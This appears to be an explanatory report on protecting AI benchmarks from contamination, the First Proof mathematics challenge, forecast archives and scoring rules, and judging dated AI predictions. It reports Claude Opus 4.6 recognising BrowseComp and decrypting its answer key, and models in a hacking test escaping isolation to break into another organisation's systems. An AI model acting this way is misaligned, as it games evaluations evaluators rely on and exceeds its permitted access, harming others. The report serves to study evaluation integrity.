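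No published study seems to have measured what share of marked documents a canary filter catches. A developer could find out by planting a known number of marked files in its raw data and counting how many the filter misses. Those files may have more influence than their number suggests, because programs that select high-quality pages can favor benchmark text. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English models, tested several of these programs on a large collection of web text that included 35 hidden benchmark documents. One program ranked the benchmark documents so highly that keeping only the top 5% of pages would make a leaked question about 20 times more likely to appear in a given batch of training data.

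### Encrypting a test and publishing the key

A canary string protects a test only if every developer looks for it, while encryption requires no effort from developers because a model learns nothing useful from scrambled text. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends encrypting test data and publishing the key next to it. A password-protected zip file is enough, but ordinary compression isn't, because some of the programs that collect web pages for training automatically unpack compressed files.

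Publishing the key lets any researcher run the test without asking permission. The encryption still works against programs that gather text from the web, because they don't normally look for passwords, but it only protects against accidental collection. Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers want clean tests and won't try to cheat. They also recommend a licence that forbids people from sharing altered versions, since one decrypted copy on a public website would undo the protection.

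A model that can use the web may be able to find and decrypt a test's answers, as happened with BrowseComp. OpenAI designed BrowseComp to measure how well AI agents find obscure facts online, and released its 1,266 problems in encrypted form but made the key public. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted answers. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies this as a hazard because it caused no actual harm.

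The leaks had little effect on the score. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic corrected its results after an improved detector found unintended solutions to 11 of the 1,266 problems in the multi-agent setting, where several copies of the model work together. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those 11 problems. The model solved eight of them, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Anthropic used a different rule for the model working alone. The detector found three more unintended solutions there, and Anthropic marked them wrong without a second attempt, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If it had done the same in the multi-agent setting, that score would have been 85.94%. Both rules are defensible, though marking the answers wrong penalises the model for problems it might have solved in the intended way, and rerunning them gives it another try. Anthropic published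 the old scores, the new scores and the reason for the change, but it should have fixed one rule for both settings before the first run. It also rechecked only the best-scoring version of the single-agent test.

### Tests that need a secret key

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three levels of this problem. A model's search may return links that reveal the name of the test, a page with useful background, such as the article the question was based on, or a page with both the question and the answer. The middle level is hard to judge when the test measures whether a model is dangerous. Suppose the company from the uplift example lets its model search the web while it answers the 100 laboratory questions. If the model finds a missing step in a published paper, the answer should count, because a malicious user could get the same help. If the model copies the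 answer from a leaked answer key, the answer doesn't show that it could help a user whose problem isn't on the test.

Filtering the training data can't stop a model from finding answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report, for each run, whether the model had network access and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts. They had two outside coders examine documents that report test results. In 21 of these, the model could have obtained answers during the test, but only one fully described the precautions. The coders often disagreed about when the question about precautions applied, so the figure is rough.

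Blocking known leaks works only until someone posts another copy, and cutting off the network isn't always reliable. In July 2026, according to Angulo and colleagues, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. Their developer had deliberately relaxed some safeguards for the test. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key that way. Organisers don't have to rely on a blocklist or on isolation if they keep the key off any system the model might reach.

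*MedPhysBench* generates its 1,200 questions from a secret key, which the organisers never publish or record in the logs. Anyone can run a practice version, but a developer that wants an official score has to ask the organisers to run the test. The organisers have published a hash of the question data. If the questions leak, they can generate new ones from a new key, but would then have to publish a new hash. Generating new questions works well for calculations, because the software can change the numbers, but not for questions about fixed facts, such as BrowseComp's. For those, the organisers have to keep the answers on a separate machine and do the grading there.

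Some organisers also keep the questions secret. Google DeepMind (2026) has announced a pilot with outside partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The pilot tests a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions and prevents the company from using them to prepare its models.

The drawback of a secret answer key is that someone has to run the tests for everyone else. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five public leaderboards with hidden answers and found that researchers often avoided them. For an average of 4.2 models per leaderboard, developers reported results on the practice questions instead of submitting the model. This is a serious problem for a test that hundreds of research groups want to use, but it matters less for a test of dangerous capabilities, which only a few developers and government institutes need to run.

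## First Proof: answers locked until a set date

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a project to test AI systems on ten problems from their own research. On 5 February they posted the problems in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), with encrypted copies of their unpublished proofs, each about five pages or less. They invited anyone to try an AI system on the problems before the answers were unlocked, shortly before midnight Pacific time on 13 February. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the eleven, explained the motive in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. He said that almost all papers about using language models come from the companies that make them, and that "it comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

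Encrypting the proofs stopped entrants from copying them and committed the organisers to their answers before they saw any entry. Unlike Rivest's puzzles, this method relied on the organisers to release the answers on time.

Locking the answers also couldn't protect anything that had already leaked. While choosing the problems, the organisers had tried about 20 candidates on Google's and OpenAI's models. They opted out of having their chats used for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. A short sketch of one proof had also been on the mathematician Martin Hairer's homepage for some time. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found the sketch and cited it as a detailed proof.

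### Two claims of six solutions

OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model that was still in training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first thought its attempts at six problems (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were probably right. It withdrew its claim about problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis, which left "at least five" with a high chance of being correct.

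Google DeepMind also claimed six solutions. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, reported that their agent Aletheia had solved problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, although only five of the seven experts they consulted accepted its proof of problem 8. *RMA* (2026), a paper about another mathematical agent, later had experts grade the same six solutions without knowing which system had produced them. The experts unanimously accepted five and reached no conclusion on the sixth.

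About five of each company's six solutions therefore still counted as correct. Together, these solutions cover every problem except 1 and 3, if problem 8 counts. In the organisers' own tests, publicly available models had produced essentially correct answers only to problems 9 and 10.

Google DeepMind can show that it finished before the answers became public. Feng and colleagues emailed their solutions to the organisers at 11:07 pm on 13 February, 52 minutes before the deadline, with a first estimate of which ones were correct. Mohammed Abouzaid, the lead organiser, later confirmed publicly that the solutions existed before the deadline. The email mistakenly left out one of Aletheia's two solutions to problem 10, but the one it included was also correct. The team says it lacked internal permission to publish its results earlier. A public hash would have let readers check the timing without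 relying on Abouzaid's word, and without revealing the results.

OpenAI posted its attempts at midnight, a minute after the answers opened. Its account mentions no hash or earlier deposit, so it doesn't by itself prove that the attempts were finished before the answers opened. Still, nobody could have read ten research proofs and rewritten the attempts in a minute, and a company that had copied the answers is unlikely to have posted a wrong proof of problem 2.

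### Human help, retries and grading

Locking the answers did not control how entrants produced their attempts. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and passed material between the model and ChatGPT to check and format it. For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The model also changed during the week because training continued. It solved problems 9 and 10 at the start, problem 6 later, and problem 4 two days after that, so the five successes came from several versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

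*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a newsletter article, called this human input "strictly against the rules". The project's website said that a system should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help isolating the core of a problem. OpenAI's suggestions are a borderline case, because the model proposed the strategies but people judged which ones were worth another try. The organisers had chosen not to enforce any rules, because they wanted to learn from this first batch how to design a proper benchmark. Without a transcript of every exchange, outsiders can't tell how much the suggestions helped.

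Google DeepMind used a stricter procedure. Its staff pasted in the problems unchanged, ran a verification prompt fixed in advance, and never edited the output. But they ran two versions of Aletheia and admit that they drew on their own expertise to pick a preferred solution to each problem. One version solved four problems and the other solved five, including the disputed problem 8, and together they solved six.

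Nobody had fixed a grading standard either. Feng and colleagues counted a proof as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions. The experts on problem 8 agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether the missing detail was minor. Google DeepMind had recruited these experts itself, and some of its reviewers were partly affiliated with Google.

### The organisers run the second batch

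For the second batch, the organisers kept the problems private until they had finished testing and grading. They ran every system themselves between 28 May and 1 June (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine or check its answers. University teams built the harnesses: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), Moonshot (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton).

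Each system received the ten problems once and had 24 hours to answer them on cloud machines the organisers controlled. This ruled out human hints and stopped the teams from choosing among several runs. The systems could use only models that were already public, so no company could enter one that was still changing. A harness could still attempt a problem many times, but its software had to choose among the attempts, and the organisers published the cost. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the cost at about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone.

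About 30 specialists graded the solutions, which were labelled with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees graded each one. There were 39 solutions instead of 40 because repeated errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6. Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. Solutions passed if they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers asked referees who were torn between minor and major revisions whether they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix the gap without anyone reviewing the correction. A rule like this might have settled the argument over Aletheia's answer to problem 8.

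Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but no system solved all seven. ProofCouncil passed on six, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot on five each, and Momus on one. In total, 17 of the 39 solutions passed.

A pass meant the mathematics was right or easily repaired, not that a journal would accept the paper. The organisers told referees not to mark a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Three systems passed on problem 2 by adapting, without proper credit, a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of the solutions reused his labels. The organisers said a human who submitted such work would have been flagged for plagiarism.

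The referees were more independent than experts chosen by a developer, but not fully independent. The people who contributed the problems suggested the referees, and Schwartz seems to have refereed solutions to his own problem, since one referee complained that a solution cited other papers but not "mine". The contributors promised not to work for AI companies between March and September. The project accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not use them to pay its editors or directors.

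### Putting the difficulty on record

Each contributor also had to register a statement before the test, describing what was new about the proof, its general strategy and how hard the problem was. The statement helps guard against hindsight bias, which can make a problem look routine once a machine has solved it. Developers would also find it harder to complain that a problem was unreasonably hard if every machine failed.

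Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy wrote that problem 6 had taken them four or five months of serious effort. Two systems then produced essentially flawless proofs, and because of that earlier statement, nobody can now say that Greene and McCoy had thought the problem trivial. Larry Guth estimated that problem 4 had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, yet no system made substantial progress on it. The time a mathematician needed was evidently a poor guide to what the systems could do.

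Most contributors gave no probabilities, but Sam Payne and Jidong Wang did for problem 8. They thought a sufficiently advanced system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction, but only a 40–50% chance of verifying the construction correctly. No system passed, though one problem is too little to score their forecasts on.

In the statement for problem 1, the contributors wrote that they had needed several days to find their example. A referee later remarked that an expert who knew certain earlier papers could have solved the problem in a few hours. The referee may be right, and the organisers printed the remark as a footnote to the original estimate. However, they published the statements only with the results on 10 June, so readers have to trust them that the statements predate the results.

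### Limits of the second batch

Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of similar problems, ProofCouncil's six passes would be consistent with a long-run success rate between about 26% and 88%.

The results also cover only publicly available systems. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. That made the test easier for others to inspect, but the results couldn't show what the leading developers could already do in private.

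Screening the problems probably lowered the scores. In April the contributors tried each candidate on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and weaker versions of ChatGPT 5.5, under an arrangement that stored none of the data. None of those models solved any of the ten problems the organisers chose. The organisers dropped two candidates because a model had found that the answer followed quickly from published work. If they had kept both and ProofCouncil had solved them, its score would have been 8 out of 12, or 67%, instead of 60%. The effect therefore seems modest, although contributors may also have avoided problems they expected a model to solve.

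Screening put Momus at a disadvantage. It ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems, while the other three systems relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The organisers had not used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for screening because it wasn't available without data storage. Timeouts also corrupted parts of Momus's run. For both reasons, its single pass is weak evidence that Gemini was worse at mathematics.

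### The third batch

The organisers tested five systems on ten new problems between 2 and 5 October 2026. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without a harness, had solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the academic harness MerLean solved four, Anthropic's harness Siege solved three, and Humanize solved none. Humanize used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download.

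First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. The published verdicts support this for OpenAI's model, which went from five to seven, but ProofCouncil went from six to nine. ProofCouncil's gain would be two only if it were credited with the second batch's problem 6, for which it submitted nothing. The organisers had thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved that problem, but a later comparison shouldn't count it as solved for that reason.

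The improvement is probably real, but the two batches aren't directly comparable. The new problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, and ProofCouncil now ran mainly on versions of GPT-6 Astra. Costs also fell, from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model.

The organisers also had referees grade correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately instead of giving a single verdict, so poor citations were visible even when a proof was correct. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

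Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing scored zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points from submitting. It should therefore stay silent unless it thinks its proof is more likely right than wrong. Siege declined five problems and solved three of the five it attempted. The headline results count only correct solutions, however, so they treat silence and a confident wrong proof alike. Anyone who wants to know how far to trust a system's proofs needs the full scores.

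First Proof also concluded that downloadable models were much further behind the leading ones than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks in May. Humanize's score of zero is strong evidence of a gap on these problems, but it came from one model in one harness, and three of the other systems, including the two that did best, had web search switched on. The organisers plan to test downloadable models separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

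Each batch needs new problems, because a set is no longer protected once its answers are published. *RMA* reports that its agent solved eight problems in each of the first two batches, but the agent attempted them after the solutions were public. Expert graders can confirm that those proofs are correct, but not that the agent found them without help from the published answers. The organisers estimate that a typical mathematician creates and solves only a few suitable problems a year, so replacing a set is slow.

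## Dated forecast archives and how they are scored

Two First Proof contributors gave odds on their own problem, but one result can't show whether they forecast well. Judging that requires many forecasts by the same people, including the failures, and a fixed way to compare them with what happened. Forecast archives exist for this purpose.

### What an archive stores

Each entry in a forecast archive needs the exact question, a probability, the date the forecaster gave it, and a written rule for deciding whether the forecast came true (the resolution criteria). For example, *FutureEval Spring Results*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, lists a question about the average US petrol price in April 2026. Metaculus resolved it as $4.103 a gallon from official energy statistics, but questions about AI are rarely so easy to settle.

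An archive also has to keep every update. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance in January that some model will answer half of the 100 laboratory questions correctly by December. In November she hears a rumour of a high score and raises her forecast to 95%. If the archive overwrites the first number, she appears to have expected the result from the start. Organisers can prevent this by scoring the forecast that stood on a fixed day, or by averaging her score over all the days the question was open.

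Readers need to know when forecasts were made, even if nobody updates them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts that AI systems produced between 16 June and 27 July alongside Metaculus probabilities from 11 August. The Metaculus forecasters had weeks of extra news, and readers can allow for that only because the page gives the dates. Readers also need to know who was forecasting, since an average can change simply because different people answered (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, 2026).

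### Tournaments, panels, markets and bets

In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same list of questions, so nobody can drop their failures afterwards. The organisers reward accuracy, but if only the top few win prizes, entrants have a reason to give extreme forecasts, because cautious forecasts seldom win.

Organizers of expert panels question the same people repeatedly, often over several years, and ask for their reasons. This is the best way to see how opinions change. Panelists have less incentive to be accurate on questions about 2050, because their answers won't be scored for decades.

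In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and the market records every price. However, traders bet on what interests them. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?*, a spike in betting in November 2024 came from $400 million on Donald Trump's inauguration and $327 million on a Romanian election scandal. Some traders may also have inside information. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on the winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize hours before the announcement. Cancelled markets also leave gaps in the record, and if they tend to contain the worst forecasts, the remaining markets will look too accurate.

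Public bets give both people a strong incentive to be accurate, but they leave a very incomplete record because they cover only disagreements where the two could agree on terms. In a comment on a post from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against the early arrival of advanced AI. The reader asked for terms that would suit both sides, given that one could invest the money and the other could borrow. The odds in a long-term bet like this depend on interest rates as well as on beliefs about AI.

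### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The usual one in tournaments is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is

−ln(probability given to what happened),

which is also zero for a perfect forecast.

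Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 0% would worsen it to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25. If the penalty were simply the distance between p and o, she would do better by exaggerating, because her expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 30% but only 0.30 for saying 0%.

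The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most when something happens that forecasters thought nearly impossible. A forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, which is hardly worse. Their logarithmic scores are 4.61 and 6.91. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinite logarithmic score, so their average stays infinite however good their other forecasts are.

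Scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026) found a Brier score of 0.025 for Polymarket's prices a day before the outcome, compared with roughly 0.15 to 0.20 for the best forecasters in an earlier geopolitical tournament. The tournament's questions were much harder, so the lower score doesn't show that the market forecasts better.

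Another check is calibration, meaning whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. Calibration was good overall, but forecasters consistently over- or underestimated some highly consequential kinds of event. Forecasts that are well calibrated overall can therefore still be biased on a particular subject, and in the records on AI, they have persistently erred in one direction.

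### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most detailed of these records comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, or superforecasters, people who had proven accurate in earlier short-term tournaments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, then debated them in mixed groups before forecasting again. FRI rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* dates the participants' last updates to 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

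By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
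| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts' Brier score on the question is therefore (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835, and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955. Their logarithmic scores are −ln 0.086 = 2.45 and −ln 0.023 = 3.77. Lower is better on both measures, and a forecast of 50% would have scored much better than either group, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

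But events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve, and a single medal can't refute either forecast. It does favour the experts' figure, by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. A reader who had found the two figures equally credible should now give the experts' figure about a 79% chance of being the right one.

Multiplying the same ratio across all four questions gives about 65 to 1. This overstates the evidence because the questions aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that raised all four results.

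Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups were also far too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, especially the experts. A forecaster who generally expected fast technical progress would have done better on AI questions and worse on climate ones. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

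Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but neither beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast. Many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly, so a forecaster could score well by expecting little to happen, which doesn't help predict the rare events that do occur.

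### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The experts did better on AI progress, but the tournament's data don't show that people should therefore trust them about AI catastrophe. FRI compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters held no distinctive view of the danger, so identifying them doesn't help anyone decide which view to adopt.

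The finding rests on accuracy across all 38 questions. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might have been more informative, but four closely related questions are too few to tell. The participants were also fairly similar in skill, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

A correct forecast of a benchmark score supports the claim that AI systems are becoming more capable. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on whether such systems will pursue harmful goals or help people who do, whether safeguards will fail, and whether anyone will intervene in time. Someone can be right about capabilities and wrong about all the rest, so an excellent record of forecasting benchmarks gives no one special authority to predict catastrophe or to dismiss the danger.

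Waiting for the long-run forecasts to resolve won't settle the matter either. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If 2100 arrives without one, the evidence will favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1, because they gave that outcome 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

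The 22 participants therefore looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. This requires people to state beforehand what their estimate would be after each answer, and the average of those later estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal their present estimate. Suppose someone whose estimate is 20% thinks a certain warning sign has an even chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 30% if it did. She must then lower it to 10% if the sign doesn't appear, because 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. If she would stay at 20% without the sign, the average would be 25%, so her present estimate is too low by her own reasoning.

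### The expert panel

FRI began a larger project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which follows AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters for three years. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

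*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers that a panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question, repeated from the previous summer, was about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the comparison includes only these people, a change in the panel's membership can't explain the increases.

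The same update gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI and 2047 as the superforecasters'. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which each group gave about an 80% chance. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Strictly, panellists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. FRI had earlier corrected its launch report after critics noticed that it had misdescribed a question of this type, as comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record.

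A model nearly matched one of the forecasts while the survey was still open. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

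The panel's earlier forecasts also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026) checked his own forecasts as a panel member, along with other people's, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted, but they reached 40% by the end of 2025. They did so before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, so the corrections can't explain the error. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

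How bad a forecast looks can depend on the question's deadline. In 2025 the panel's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, that forecast will earn a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as recently as that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening within the year at 5%, which would score 0.90. People can be broadly right that something is coming but badly wrong about when, so an archive of AI forecasts needs questions with both near and distant deadlines.

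### AI Digest's yearly surveys

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly survey in which anyone can forecast the year ahead. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people answered the first one between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The respondents came mostly through X and the site's newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results:

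| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath result while the forecasting survey was still open. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than o3's score, so the model had beaten their forecast before the year began. Later respondents had much better information, and their answers raised the overall median to 40%. Seen alone, that apparently near-perfect median would suggest that the whole group had foreseen the jump.

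An incorrect starting figure partly explains the forecasters' worst miss on a benchmark. AI Digest told them that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. An archive should therefore also keep the background information that forecasters saw.

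Respondents did worse on questions that were not about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. One question could not be resolved because OpenAI stopped rating the risk it covered.

People in the survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the year's results about as well as people who expected them later, which is some further evidence that short-run accuracy is separate from long-run beliefs. AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

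### AI forecasters and leaked outcomes

AI systems now make forecasts too, and the quickest way to test them is to ask about past events. But their training data may contain the outcome, and a web search may return an article written after the event. Telling a model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve this, just as it didn't for Fischhoff's students. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to answer as if the outcome were unknown.

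Even a few leaked answers can change how forecasters compare. On past questions, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111, where lower is better. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If a leaked answer cuts the score on a question from 0.2 to zero, leaks on 1.5% of the questions would account for the whole difference.

FRI's solution, described in *ForecastBench* (2024), is to use only questions that are still unresolved when the forecaster answers. In July 2026 FRI concluded that the best AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters on this test. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. Metaculus runs a new comparison each season. Wilson (2026) reports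 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since launched a dashboard on which AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites their accuracy on ForecastBench as a reason to consult them. ForecastBench measured that accuracy on questions whose answers could soon be checked. The results give no more assurance about the models' estimates of catastrophe than the tournament gave about those of its most accurate participants.

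## When a dated prediction comes due: wording, judges and self-grading

Forecasting tournament organisers write the rule for settling a question before anyone answers it. People who make predictions in interviews, essays and bets often leave the rule vague or apply it themselves. Their predictions can end in an argument even when the deadline is clear, because a deadline doesn't specify how to judge the outcome.

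### "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it may be writing essentially all of it. He doesn't specify which code he meant in the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported the claim as "90% of all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from his twelve-month prediction.

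In September, when the six months ended, Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked if he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code. The share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted scripts run once and thrown away. Redwood, which relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, concluded that the prediction had probably failed, even on the charitable reading that Amodei meant only his own company.

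Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put the measured share of the company's merged lines written by Claude at more than 80% as of May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. According to a footnote, company leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. The Decoder still put "over 90%" in its headline about the publication.

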